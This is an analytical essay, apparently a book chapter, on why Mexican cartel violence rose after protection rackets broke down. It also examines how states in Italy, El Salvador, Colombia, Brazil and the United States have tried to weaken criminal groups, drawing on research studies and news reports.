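For about forty years, Mexican drug traffickers seldom had to hide from the police or fight them, because they could bribe them. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) controlled the presidency, the states and the police, and its officials let traffickers work in return for a share of the profits. Traffickers killed one another over failed deals, but far less often than Colombian traffickers did. In the 1990s they began to build private armies, and they have fought one another, and sometimes the state, ever since.

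Snyder and Durán Martínez (2009), in *Drugs, Violence, and State-Sponsored Protection Rackets in Mexico and Colombia*, explain both the long peace and its end. In a state-sponsored protection racket, a trafficker pays an official to enforce the law against his rivals but not against him. Mexican officials also expected traffickers to inform on competitors, especially anyone smuggling without permission, and to supply enough arrests to satisfy the United States. The officials kept the power to imprison traffickers who broke these terms.

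### Why one protector is better than six

An official can sell protection to traffickers only if they believe that he could otherwise put them out of business and that he will keep his word. To keep it, he has to stay in his job, and other officials must not be free to arrest the people he has promised to protect.

Suppose officials keep their promises nine times out of ten. If one official controls the whole route to the border, a load of cocaine has a 90 per cent chance of getting through. If the route crosses six districts, each controlled by a different official, the chance falls to about 53 per cent and the trafficker has to pay six bribes, so he may do better to spend the money on gunmen.

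An official can also get larger bribes when there are several cartels in his territory. Suppose he could win a promotion worth 100,000 dollars to him by shutting a cartel down. If it is the only one, it has to pay him only slightly more than that. If there are two, and each would lose a million dollars by going out of business, they bid against each other for his favour, much as Bandiera's landowners did for the mafia's. He therefore has good reason to stop a war that might leave him with one cartel or none.

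| In one territory | Expected violence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One protector, one cartel | Low | Neither has a competitor |
| One protector, several cartels | Moderate | Cartels compete, but the protector can impose a peace |
| Several protectors, one cartel | Moderate | Officials compete for the cartel's money |
| Several protectors, several cartels | High | Nobody can guarantee anything |

Mexico under the PRI belonged in the second row, with a protector strong enough to keep violence fairly low. By the late 1990s, it had moved to the last row.

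### Honest reforms and new governors

The breakdown came partly from attempts to reduce corruption. In 1985 the government closed the Federal Security Directorate, an intelligence agency whose officers were involved in the drug trade. It fired many corrupt officials and transferred others, and from 1988 each new attorney general brought in a new team. An official who might lose his post within months had reason to demand as much as he could from a single deal.

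Then in 1996 the attorney general's office changed how it divided the country. Its three zones, north, centre and south, had roughly matched the way the main cartels operated. The new scheme gave each of three senior prosecutors a scattered set of states. One was responsible for both Baja California, on the Pacific border with the United States, and Quintana Roo, on the Caribbean. Field offices and state governments gained more independence, so traffickers had more people to bribe and less idea which of them mattered. The Gulf cartel formed its first paramilitary group the following year.

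Cocaine made all this more dangerous. American pressure on the Caribbean route in the 1980s had pushed Colombian traffickers towards Mexico, and they brought a drug far more profitable than marijuana.

The statistical evidence for this account is thin, as Snyder and Durán Martínez admit, because nobody counted drug-related murders separately in the 1990s. They looked instead at whether neighbouring states had similar murder rates, as one would expect if a single authority coordinated the police. Neighbouring states did have similar rates from 1981 to 1996, but not from 1997 to 2003. But the PRI also lost its majority in the lower house of Congress in 1997, so the timing can't be used to tell which change mattered.

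In *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?*, Trejo and Ley (2017) attribute the breakdown mainly to state elections. In 1989 the PRI lost the governorship of Baja California to the conservative National Action Party (PAN), and it later lost other states. New governors replaced senior and middle-ranking officials in the state prosecutors' offices and the state judicial police, where traffickers had arranged much of their protection. Traffickers no longer knew who would protect them or for how long. They built militias to defend themselves against rivals and the incoming authorities, and once their own territory was secure, they used them to attack neighbouring traffickers' territory.

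The two political scientists built a database of murders between cartels from 1995 to 2006 and found that this violence spread as governorships changed parties. They also interviewed state politicians and officials, including former opposition governors, some of whom had unintentionally set off a war. The timing is useful evidence because these wars began before the federal government launched a major campaign against drugs. States also changed parties in different years, which makes the result easier to interpret than if a single national reform had affected them all at once. The finding is still a correlation, and the murder data come from newspapers, which may have reported cartel killings more freely once the PRI had lost power.

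The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes in its summary of their later book that Mexico's overall murder rate fell in the same decade. The overall rate could fall while cartel killings rose because cartel killings were a small part of the total. Even in 2007, according to Snyder and Durán Martínez, drug-related killings made up about 26 per cent of murders nationally, though 86 per cent in Sinaloa.

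This does not mean that democracy has to bring cartel wars. In *Why Cartels Went to War* (2020), Trejo and Ley argue that Mexico's new leaders left the army, police and courts largely unreformed. A new governor could remove the officials who had kept the bargain, but he had no honest police force to replace them.

### What a close election can show

In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón of the PAN sent the army against the cartels, and murders rose sharply. That alone doesn't prove that the campaign caused the rise, because he sent troops to places where violence was already getting worse. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, instead compared towns where a PAN candidate for mayor had barely won with towns where one had barely lost. A town where the party took 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one where it took 49.5, except that a PAN mayor is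 more likely to help the president's campaign. If murders then rise only in the towns the PAN won, the mayor's party is the most likely cause.

Killings rose substantially there. An earlier version of Dell's paper reports that most of the dead were people in the drug trade. The pattern suggests that a crackdown weakened the local cartel and that rivals then tried to seize its territory. Dell also modelled traffickers as choosing the cheapest route to the United States through the road network. When a PAN victory made one town harder to cross, traffic shifted to towns on alternative routes.

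A new mayor may also have ended deals between the local police and traffickers, which would be Trejo and Ley's explanation on a smaller scale. Dell's comparison can't easily separate the two explanations, because both begin with the election and leave the local cartel exposed.

### Removing the boss

Calderón's government concentrated on arresting or killing cartel leaders. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* compared murders before and after these removals with the trend in similar places where no leader was removed. It found that removing a leader increased both cartel-related killings and murders among the general population. The extra cartel killings came mostly in the first six months, while the other murders stayed high for longer.

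Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* gives four explanations from that study. Lieutenants may fight over the succession, or another cartel may attack the leaderless one while it is weak. Gunmen who have lost their commander may start robbing and extorting local people, which would explain why murders outside the drug trade continued for longer. The cartel may also take revenge on the government.

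Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, independently reached a similar result using monthly murder figures and the dates when cartel leaders were captured. They estimate that a capture raised the murder rate in the municipality where it happened by about 80 per cent for at least a year, with smaller increases elsewhere in the cartel's territory. According to the Cato Institute's summary of their work, the effect came mainly from deaths of working-age men. Domestic violence and infant mortality didn't change, so a general decline in local conditions probably doesn't explain the rise in murders. The first big military operations did not themselves increase murders, which suggests that the rise came from the loss of the leader rather than the arrival of soldiers.

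In a review of the research, the Mexico Violence Resource Project reports that killing a leader leads to more violence than arresting him, and that removing middle-ranking members may reduce violence for a while. Calderón and her co-authors, however, found that removing lieutenants also increased murders, chiefly in towns on smuggling routes.

### From smuggling to taxing orchards

Removing leaders also left many more groups. Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies armed conflicts, found that at least 107 of the Mexican criminal groups it had identified began as splinters of others. A splinter group may have no supplier in Colombia and control no border crossing, but its gunmen can still extort bus drivers. Larger groups also looked for local income, because legal marijuana and cheaper cocaine in the United States had cut into their profits. They turned to protection rackets, theft,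 extortion and kidnapping migrants, as well as to heroin.

The western state of Michoacán grows much of the world's avocado crop and many of Mexico's limes. Its orchards attract racketeers much as Sicily's lemon groves did. Criminal groups charge growers and packers by weight, and some also decide when growers may pick. In October 2025 gunmen killed Bernardo Bravo, a lime growers' leader from Apatzingán who had spoken out against the payments. Some groups now lay improvised landmines around farmland, which lets them hold an area with fewer men but endangers farm workers. Elsewhere, groups steal fuel from the state oil company's pipelines or charge bus and taxi drivers for the right to work a route.

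All of this is easier with a friendly town hall, whose officials control the local police and know who owns what. Between 2007 and 2012 cartels attacked hundreds of local officials and candidates, even though bribes attract less attention than murders. Trejo and Ley (2019), in *High-Profile Criminal Violence*, argue that the cartels were trying to take over local government. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico*, this would give them control over taxation, violence and the local economy, both legal and illegal. The cartels tended to attack where the mayor was vulnerable, especially where a hostile party held power in the capital and had little interest in protecting the mayor. Attacks were most frequent around local elections, when a new mayor was about to take over.

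The killings have continued. *Violence as Strategy* (2026) cites news reports of at least 23 candidates killed before the 2021 elections, and most counts for 2024 exceed 30. The counts vary because some include people who had not yet registered as candidates, and the motive is often unknown. Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, the centre of the avocado trade, had demanded tougher action against the cartels. A gunman killed him at a Day of the Dead festival on 1 November 2025.

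### How many people work for the cartels?

Cartels don't disclose their size, so Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, estimated it from ten years of figures on murders, missing people and imprisonment. They calculated how large the cartels must be, and how fast they must recruit, to survive these losses. They estimated that the cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022, which would make them one of the country's largest employers. To avoid collapse, the cartels had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week, which over a year is at least a tenth of their membership.

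The policy conclusion is that imprisoning more members would still leave Mexico with more murders and larger cartels than it has now, while cutting recruitment would reduce both. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cartels recruit 360 people a week and lose 120 to killings and 110 to prison, so they grow by 130. If the state doubles imprisonment, their growth slows to 20 a week. If it halves recruitment instead, they shrink by 50 a week.

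The example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Halving recruitment and doubling imprisonment don't take equal effort, and if the state tripled imprisonment instead, the cartels would shrink by 90 a week. The model also doesn't show how a government could halve recruitment or what that would cost. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects to the claim that there is only one way to reduce violence, and adds the rule of law as a second condition. The membership figure depends on who counts as a member, and the model doesn't distinguish a full-time gunman from a teenager paid to watch a road. The estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

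Even if cartels recruited no one, violence would take three years to fall back to its already high 2012 level, according to the Complexity Science Hub, where Prieto-Curiel works.

### The war inside the Sinaloa cartel

In July 2024 Joaquín Guzmán López, a son of the imprisoned trafficker known as El Chapo, kidnapped his father's old partner, Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, and delivered him to the United States. Guzmán López later admitted the kidnapping in an American court, LatinNews reports. On 9 September 2024 war broke out between the faction led by El Chapo's sons, known as the Chapitos, and Zambada's followers, known as the Mayiza.

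Two years later, the war had led to more than 3,800 murders and 4,400 abductions, according to El Punto Crítico's *Cumple dos años guerra en Cártel de Sinaloa* (2026). The authorities had arrested 3,924 people, but the top leaders of both factions were still free. The drug trade seems to have suffered much less than the state's residents. Vanguardia's *Guerra interna del Cártel de Sinaloa no frena envío de fentanilo* (2026) describes a Crisis Group study that found the war had not slowed shipments of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, to the United States.

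Protection from officials still seems to matter in this war. After American prosecutors charged Sinaloa's governor, Rubén Rocha Moya, over alleged links to the cartel, the Mayiza gained ground. *La Mayiza Gains Ground Against Los Chapitos Following Rocha Moya Indictment* (Latin Times, 2026) quotes a businessman with alleged cartel ties, who said the Chapitos "haven't got the government protecting them in these places anymore". He is a single witness with a stake in the matter, so his account doesn't prove that the governor protected anyone. If he is right, the old trade in protection survived in a weaker form, in which a foreign indictment could suddenly end a faction's arrangement.

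The balance may be shifting again. On 20 November 2026 the armed forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores ("Chapo Isidro"), an important ally of the Mayiza, along with 15 of his men. *Chapo Isidro's Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War* (Dittmar, 2026) finds no sign that the conflict is ending.

### Jalisco after El Mencho

The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has so far avoided such a split. On 22 February 2026 soldiers killed its leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, while trying to capture him. Cartel members responded with violence across the country. According to Cuarto Poder's *Después de Nemesio, cómo quedó estructura de grupo criminal*, in July the American government identified his stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader and Gonzalo Mendoza Gaytán as second in command.

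Outsiders disagree about how firmly the stepson is in charge. Sánchez (2026), in *A seis meses de la muerte de "El Mencho"*, describes his power as absolute. Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, are more doubtful, partly because he had spent nearly two decades out of public view. Either way, the cartel has not broken into warring factions. Recorded violence in Jalisco fell by 41 per cent in the first eight months of 2026 compared with the same period of 2025, although a rise would have been expected from the research on leader removals. The cartel has few rivals in its home state, so nobody was well placed to attack it when El Mencho died.

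### Fewer recorded attacks, more missing people

President Claudia Sheinbaum, who took office in October 2024, has pursued criminal groups more aggressively than her predecessor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose slogan was "hugs, not bullets". Her government targets regional commanders and financiers as well as leaders, and by mid-June 2026 it had arrested 85 current and former officials in an operation against collusion with criminals. Recorded clashes between armed groups and state forces rose from 851 in 2024 to 1,075 in 2025. Violence by armed groups, excluding these clashes, then fell by 19 per cent nationwide in the first eight months of 2026.

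| State | Change in violence, January–August 2025 to 2026 | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sinaloa | −29% | Violence fell in the capital, Culiacán, but doubled in the port of Mazatlán |
| Michoacán | −15% | Violence rose in avocado-growing towns |
| Jalisco | −41% | The dominant cartel reduced its visible attacks |
| Morelos | +78% | Groups fought over extortion after police arrested local leaders |

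The pattern in the earlier findings seems to have repeated on a small scale in Morelos, just south of Mexico City. In 2025, police removed the men who ran extortion in two towns there, Yautepec and Cuautla. In the first eight months of 2026, Yautepec had nearly twice as much violence as in all of 2025, and Cuautla had five times as much.

The government points to a fall in murders, but about 128,000 people were missing by June 2025, and some of them may be uncounted murder victims. Guadalajara, Jalisco's capital, has had more forced disappearances than any other city. The counts of violence also depend on news reports from places where journalists have good reason not to report it. It is too early to say that the policy has worked. The fall in murders in Culiacán is probably real, and soldiers and a partial Mayiza victory both contributed to it.

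### Do Mexican groups still avoid the state?

Mexican groups are much less discreet than Provenzano's Cosa Nostra. In October 2019 soldiers in Culiacán seized Ovidio Guzmán, another of El Chapo's sons, and cartel gunmen took over much of the city until the government let him go. Crisis Group (2019) reported that residents had never known such fear. In August 2026 the Jalisco cartel blocked roads across Michoacán to protest operations against its members. Groups also attack with drones carrying explosives, and at least 54 such strikes had been recorded in 2026 by early September.

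But most of their violence is not against the state. Clashes with state forces made up 621 of the 4,314 violent incidents recorded in the first eight months of 2026, or about one in seven, and some of those clashes began when soldiers came to arrest somebody. The other incidents mostly involved rivals and civilians. When the groups do attack the federal government, they usually have the limited aim that Lessing describes, such as freeing a prisoner or deterring further arrests.

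The idea that criminal groups avoid the state fits Mexican groups worst in their treatment of local government. A mayor with a few dozen police officers can be weaker than the group that threatens him, and some groups would rather choose the mayor than hide from him. The Jalisco cartel shows that a Mexican group can still lower its profile when it has a secure territory and a reason to do so. The factions in Sinaloa can't do this while they are at war, because whichever put down its guns first would lose its territory to the other.

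## What has weakened criminal rule, and what has strengthened it?

When the Mexican state removes a cartel boss, others often fight to replace him, so arresting leaders is an unreliable way to weaken a criminal organisation. Governments have also tried to reduce an organisation's membership, seize its money, get people to inform on it and draw away its paying customers. The results are easy to misjudge, because murders may fall when a gang loses power, but also when it defeats its rivals or agrees to a truce with them.

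### Italy's law against belonging to a mafia

Until 1982, Italian prosecutors generally had to connect a mafioso to a particular murder or payment. That was hard when bosses gave orders through underlings and witnesses kept silent. Pio La Torre, a Communist member of parliament from Palermo, proposed a law making it a crime simply to belong to a mafia. Mafiosi killed him in April 1982. In September they killed Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the general the government had sent to Palermo to fight them, and Italy adopted the law within ten days.

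The law defines a mafia by its method. Its members use the intimidating power of their association, and the submission and silence it produces, to commit crimes or to gain control of businesses, permits or public contracts. Prosecutors can therefore use the fear a group has caused in a town as part of the case against its members, and they need not prove that each member personally threatened anyone.

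Prosecutors still had to show who the members were. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso whose enemies had killed two of his sons, began to explain Cosa Nostra to Falcone. He said a commission of bosses had to approve important murders, which allowed prosecutors to charge those bosses with killings that other men carried out. The Maxi Trial opened in February 1986 in a bunker beside Palermo's main prison. The court convicted more than 330 of about 475 defendants and sentenced 19 to life.

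A 1991 law offered shorter sentences and protection for their families to mafiosi who testified. Protection made it less dangerous to break the code of silence, and the seizure of mafia property left less money to reward prisoners who stayed silent. By the mid-1990s more than 1,000 former criminals were cooperating. The offer also gave people a reason to invent evidence. Several men spent more than a decade in prison for Borsellino's murder because a petty criminal, Vincenzo Scarantino, had falsely accused them.

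Strict isolation, which Italy extended to mafia bosses in 1992, stops them from running their families from prison. A prisoner typically gets one recorded visit a month, through glass. A Sicilian boss in isolation can't judge a case by phone from his cell, as a PCC leader can. The regime is harsh, and in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated Provenzano's rights by renewing his isolation when his mind had largely failed.

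Italian police attributed about 700 murders to organised crime in 1991, but in recent years they have attributed fewer than 30 a year. Part of that fall reflects Provenzano's decision to avoid attention, and a mafia at full strength could have made the same decision. But Cosa Nostra also seems to have weakened. Its commission stopped meeting after Riina's arrest in 1993, and when several bosses tried to revive it in 2018, police arrested them within months. The 'Ndrangheta suffered much less. Far fewer of its members have testified, because its groups consist largely of relatives and a member who testifies may have to accuse his father or brothers.

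### Taking the money and the town hall

The 1982 law also lets courts confiscate a suspected mafioso's property if he can't show that he acquired it lawfully, even without a criminal conviction. Since 1996, town councils and cooperatives have been able to use the confiscated houses and farmland. But most confiscated businesses have closed under state management, as many had relied on laundered money or intimidation. Their workers then lose their jobs, which can hurt the state's reputation.

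The evidence is better on the dismissal of town councils that mafias had infiltrated. *Organized Crime and Economic Growth* (Fenizia and Saggio, 2024) uses Italian social security records to compare towns whose councils the government dismissed with similar towns, before and after the dismissals. Dismissing a council increased employment, the number of firms and the price of industrial property. The effects were concentrated in industries that mafias dominated and in towns where fewer of the old politicians won re-election. This suggests that the towns gained because the mafia lost its hold on the council, since more competent administrators alone should have helped other industries about as much.

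Dismissal also puts unelected officials in charge of the town, often for 18 months or more. The government has dismissed some councils two or three times, so the mafia can evidently return once elections resume.

### Why refusing together is safer

In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published a letter in a local newspaper telling his "dear extortionist" that he would not pay. Few other businessmen supported him, and gunmen killed him that August. In 2004 a group of young people put up stickers across the city with the message that a people who pay the *pizzo*, or protection money, have no dignity. Their association, Addiopizzo ("goodbye, *pizzo*"), lists businesses that refuse to pay and asks shoppers to buy from them. More than 1,000 businesses have joined.

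Refusing to pay extortion is safer when more shopkeepers refuse. Suppose the fee is 6,000 euros a year and a fire would cost a shopkeeper 30,000. The clan can burn only three shops a year before it attracts more police attention than the fees are worth, and it chooses them at random from those that refuse. If more than 15 shops refuse, each one's expected loss from fire is less than the fee.

| Shops that refuse | Chance of a fire | Expected loss from refusing | Cheaper choice |
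|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 30,000 | pay |
| 10 | 30% | 9,000 | pay |
| 15 | 20% | 6,000 | no difference |
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 | refuse |

Once more than 15 shops refuse, each of them is better off refusing, but it is difficult to get the first 15 to do it. A public list helps because shopkeepers can see how many others have joined, and the promise of extra customers makes up for some of the risk. In practice, a clan would not choose its targets at random and could go after the organiser, as it did with Grassi. It is also hard to measure how much Addiopizzo has reduced extortion, because the businesses most willing to join may be those that mafiosi had left alone.

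### Mass arrests in El Salvador

El Salvador's government tried to imprison almost all gang members at once. On 26 March 2022 gunmen killed 62 people, more than on any other day in over three decades, and the authorities blamed MS-13. Parliament, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, approved a state of emergency the next day. Police could arrest people without a warrant, and the penalty for gang membership rose from 20 to 40 years. By December the prisons held about 100,000 people, up from 40,000. Parliament has renewed the emergency every month since. The 57th extension lasts until 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

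El Salvador's gangs lost control of the streets quickly. Reporters from El Faro, a news outlet that Bukele regards as an enemy, visited 14 communities that gangs had ruled for years and found that, ten months into the emergency, the gangs had all but vanished (Meléndez-Sánchez 2023, *Bukele Has Defeated El Salvador's Gangs—for Now*). Their finding is more direct evidence about criminal rule than a murder rate would be.

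Murders fell sharply too. Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy*, built a synthetic El Salvador, as Freire had done for São Paulo:

synthetic El Salvador ≈ 0.74 × Guatemala + 0.16 × Honduras + 0.10 × Mexico

El Salvador had 5.2 murders per 100,000 people in the first quarter of 2022 and 1.0 in the second. The synthetic El Salvador still had about 5 in the second quarter, so the crackdown appears to have reduced murders by 80 per cent. The researchers applied the same test to six other countries and found no comparable break. But with only seven countries in the comparison, El Salvador would show the largest break about one time in seven by chance alone.

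They also compared monthly murder rates in the departments of El Salvador and Honduras and reported a 48 per cent reduction. But they treated a change in the logarithm of the murder rate as a percentage, and the exact reduction is about 38 per cent. The same shortcut led them to estimate that detentions explain half of the reduction, when the share should be less than a third. The rest might have come from gang members going into hiding or leaving the country. Street robbery fell by 29 per cent, but the researchers found no measurable change in assault, car theft or other theft.

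The crackdown also gets credit for a decline that began long before it. Crisis Group notes that the murder rate had already fallen by 80 per cent between 2015 and 2021, to 18 per 100,000 people. By 2023 it was around 2, so more than four-fifths of the total fall came before the mass arrests.

### The deal before the crackdown

Part of that earlier decline probably came from a secret agreement. In 2019 Bukele's government began negotiating with the mostly imprisoned leaders of MS-13 and the two factions of 18th Street. The leaders promised to limit violence, and in return they wanted better prison conditions and protection from extradition. There is evidence that the government released at least one of them early.

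Meléndez-Sánchez argues that this deal left the gangs unable to resist the crackdown. The gangs had broken it with killing sprees in April 2020 and November 2021. Each time, Bukele threatened them and sent in the army, but they did not fight back, and talks resumed within days. They expected the same in March 2022. By the time they understood that talks would not resume, the police had arrested too many of them for the gangs to resist.

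The deal had also divided the gangs. The leaders got most of the benefits, while members on the street had to give up violence that they used to make money and settle scores. The leaders refused to appoint substitutes because they wanted to keep control from prison, so the government only had to cut them off from everybody else. The PCC rotates its posts, which protects it against this tactic.

In effect, the government had taught the gangs to expect repression only under certain conditions, then dropped those conditions without warning. Other governments would find this hard to repeat, because gangs elsewhere now know how the deal ended. *The Bukele Model* (2024) also attributes the crackdown's success partly to the deal, and its account of the crackdowns in Honduras and Ecuador suggests that attempts to copy it are likely to disappoint.

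### The people in the cells

By October 2026 El Salvador had detained about 93,000 people under the emergency and convicted just over 10,500 of them, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. The government has released about 8,000 people, whom officials call a "margin of error".

Its own early figures imply a much larger error. In April 2022 Bukele said that 70,000 gang members were free. After 64,000 arrests, his defence minister said that 30,000 were still free. Meléndez-Sánchez calculates from these figures that the police had arrested 40,000 gang members and 24,000 people who did not belong to gangs. Courts could have released many of them, but Bukele's allies had already packed the constitutional court and forced a third of the country's judges to retire.

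Prisoners have also died in large numbers. In July 2026, Amnesty International alleged crimes against humanity and counted 470 deaths in custody, as Mateos (2026) reports in *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*. By November, a Salvadoran legal aid group had counted 584, according to Diario Co Latino's *Ingrid Escobar denuncia "deriva autoritaria" y aumento a 584 muertes en cárceles* (2026). The higher count averages about 127 deaths a year, about the same as the yearly number of murders in a country of just over six million people with a murder rate of 2 per 100,000. The comparison is rough, since some prisoners would have died of illness anyway.

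### Does El Salvador refute the theory of prison gangs?

In Lessing's model, indiscriminate arrests strengthen a prison gang, but El Salvador made indiscriminate arrests and its gangs collapsed. The model depends on the gang being able to make prison better or worse for a dealer. In the table, the dealer is again one for whom two years in prison without the gang's help is as bad as losing 30,000 dollars. Where the gang controls the prison, its help makes those two years only as bad as losing 10,000 dollars.

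| Policy | Chance of prison if he refuses the gang's orders | Chance if he obeys | Who controls the prison | Most the gang can charge, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | Gang | 2,000 |
| Arrest nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | Gang | 18,000 |
| Arrest nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | State | 0 |
| No extra arrests | 20% | 40% | State | 0 |

Mass arrests make a gang far more powerful if it runs the prison, but they don't help it if the state is in control. El Salvador has experienced both. According to Meléndez-Sánchez, its crackdowns in the mid-2000s helped turn scattered local cliques into national organisations. After 2022, the state isolated gang leaders and held thousands of prisoners with no outside contact. El Salvador's experience therefore refutes the claim that repression always strengthens prison gangs, but it is consistent with Lessing's explanation of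 when it does.

The last row suggests that a government could break a prison gang's hold over dealers without arresting anyone else. But the model leaves out the gang's ability to harm people on the street. El Salvador dealt with that by arresting most of the people who could have done the harm.

Few countries could do the same. El Salvador arrested about one in every 100 residents in the first year. If Brazil imprisoned the same share of its people as El Salvador had by the end of 2022, it would have more than three million prisoners.

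Slower imprisonment achieves much less. Prieto-Curiel (2025), in *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work*, simulated the lives of Mexican cartel members born in 1990. On average, each could have spent about 42 years in a cartel between joining and dying of natural causes. Killings prevented 33 per cent of those years, retirement 12 per cent and prison only 9 per cent. Members spent the other 46 per cent in a cartel. Only about a third ever went to prison, on average nearly ten years after joining. Doubling every sentence reduced the share of years spent in a cartel to 41 per cent. If nobody had rejoined a cartel after prison, it would have fallen to 36 per cent.

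The simulation overstates the effect of imprisonment by assuming that members do nothing for the cartel while in prison, and understates it by assuming that longer sentences deter nobody. It also doesn't show how a prison could persuade every member to quit.

### Truces that depend on the people who made them

In 2012 an earlier government of El Salvador helped MS-13 and 18th Street negotiate a truce, and moved about 30 of their leaders to less strict prisons. Lessing notes that murders fell by about half almost immediately, which showed how much control the leaders had. But the gangs kept collecting extortion money, and most voters disliked the deal. Officials denied their part in it and then withdrew support, and the next government sent the leaders back to maximum security. In 2015 the country had about 100 murders per 100,000 people, more than before the truce.

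Around 2000, the paramilitary leader and drug trafficker Diego Murillo, known as Don Berna, brought Medellín's *combos* into one hierarchy. This helped reduce the murder rate from more than 170 per 100,000 in 2002 to about 35 in 2007, as did a large military operation and the demobilisation of paramilitaries. Residents called the period *donbernabilidad*, a pun on the Spanish word for governability. After Colombia extradited him to the United States in 2008, his lieutenants fought over the succession, and by 2009 the murder rate was back above 90. The *combos* had also lost the money he used to give them, so they turned to protection fees and local drug sales, which increased their rule over residents.

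A later arrangement, made in 2013, has lasted longer. Medellín's main criminal organisations agreed to stop fighting one another, and murders have since fallen well below their level under Don Berna. This has saved many lives but has not weakened criminal rule. No single extradition can end the truce, because it depends on several organisations that would all lose money in a war. Lessing reports that arrests of the city's top bosses between 2018 and 2020 had little effect on how the *combos* governed.

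### Mixing rivals in Ceará's prisons

The north-eastern Brazilian state of Ceará had a truce too. In 2015 the PCC, the Comando Vermelho and a local gang, Guardiões do Estado, sent orders from prison to stop fighting. Rivals marched through the streets together, and residents could again visit neighbouring districts. The gangs also banned robbery, so the truce extended their rule while making people safer. The truce fell apart after the national alliance between the PCC and the Comando Vermelho collapsed in 2016.

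After massacres in several Brazilian prisons, Ceará began housing each gang separately in 2017. This kept prisoners alive, but it also gave each gang its own territory inside the prisons. Panoramas' *Proposal by Brazilian politician sparks wave of terrorist attacks by prison gangs* explains that in January 2019 a new prisons secretary, Mauro Albuquerque, said he would end the practice. The rival gangs then joined forces against the state and carried out more than 300 attacks in over 50 municipalities in two months. Albuquerque kept his job and went on to house the gangs together.

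His department took back much of the control inside the prisons. In Justice Trends' *From crime hubs to schools of transformation*, a Ceará prison official says that there were nearly 1,000 escapes a year before the reform and 113 in the five years after it. Guards seized 4,700 phones in the first three months of 2019 and about 300 in the third quarter. Both sets of figures come from the people who ran the reform, and guards may also have found fewer phones because prisoners hid them better.

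The effect outside prison is harder to judge. Americas Quarterly reported in 2019 that no Brazilian state had seen a clearer fall in violent crime than Ceará. The prison policy may have contributed, but the gangs had also stopped fighting each other so that they could attack the government. In February 2020 the state recorded 456 killings, up from 164 a year earlier. The Rio Times (2020) reports that 289 people died during the 11 days when part of the police force was on strike. The wider improvement did not last after the strike, and the following year Ceará had the highest murder rate in Brazil, according to figures cited by Aziani (2022).

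The policy therefore seems to have weakened the gangs inside prison without ending their rule outside. It may also have made their wars harder to stop, because leaders who can't send orders from prison can't call a ceasefire.

### The raid that did not hold the ground

In October 2025 Rio's police raided Alemão and Penha to take members and territory from the Comando Vermelho. It was the deadliest police operation in Brazil's history. Officers arrested more than 100 people and seized about 90 rifles. Many of the dead were on a wooded hillside between the two areas, where police had waited for retreating gunmen. The next day, residents carried dozens of bodies down to a square. The main target, Edgar Alves de Andrade, escaped. The police then left, and the Comando Vermelho kept control of the area.

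A gang that recruits easily can replace heavy losses if nobody occupies its territory. Rio's record gives little reason to expect more raids to work. Police killed 416 people in the state in 2013 and 1,814 in 2019, but Lessing reported in 2022 that the Comando Vermelho still held more favela territory than any other armed group in the city. The police occupations that began in 2008 reduced violence more than raids did, as long as the state had enough officers for them.

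### Calling criminals terrorists

The United States has tried to weaken criminal groups by changing their legal status and by using military force. In February 2025 it listed six Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, along with MS-13 and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. That September, American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that they said were carrying drugs. In October the administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels and called suspected smugglers "unlawful combatants". The attacks had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year.

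A terrorist listing lets the government freeze a group's assets and prosecute its supporters, but it doesn't authorise such attacks. The claim of armed conflict goes further, because in a war soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Many international lawyers reject the claim. The usual test requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting between it and the state, and shipping cocaine to willing buyers doesn't count as fighting.

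A criminal organisation can thus acquire a political status it never sought. The American labels expose it to the dangers of being treated as an enemy in war, but do not bring the kind of peace deal that the Clan del Golfo hoped to gain by presenting itself as political.

The United States added the PCC and the Comando Vermelho to the list on 5 June 2026. In the order, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that they had committed terrorist acts or posed a significant risk of doing so. The order allows the government to freeze their US assets without warning. The Brazilian senator Flávio Bolsonaro, an opposition candidate for president, had asked for the listing, according to Jornal do Commercio, although American officials had been considering it for months.

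Brazil's government objected to the listing mainly because it feared American military force on Brazilian soil. Its foreign ministry told Congress of this risk, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Itamaraty* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet. An American spokeswoman ruled out operations in Brazil and said the aim was to cut off the groups' money (Correio do Povo's *EUA descartam ações no Brasil após classificação de facções como terroristas*). Brazil had some reason to doubt this assurance after the boat attacks.

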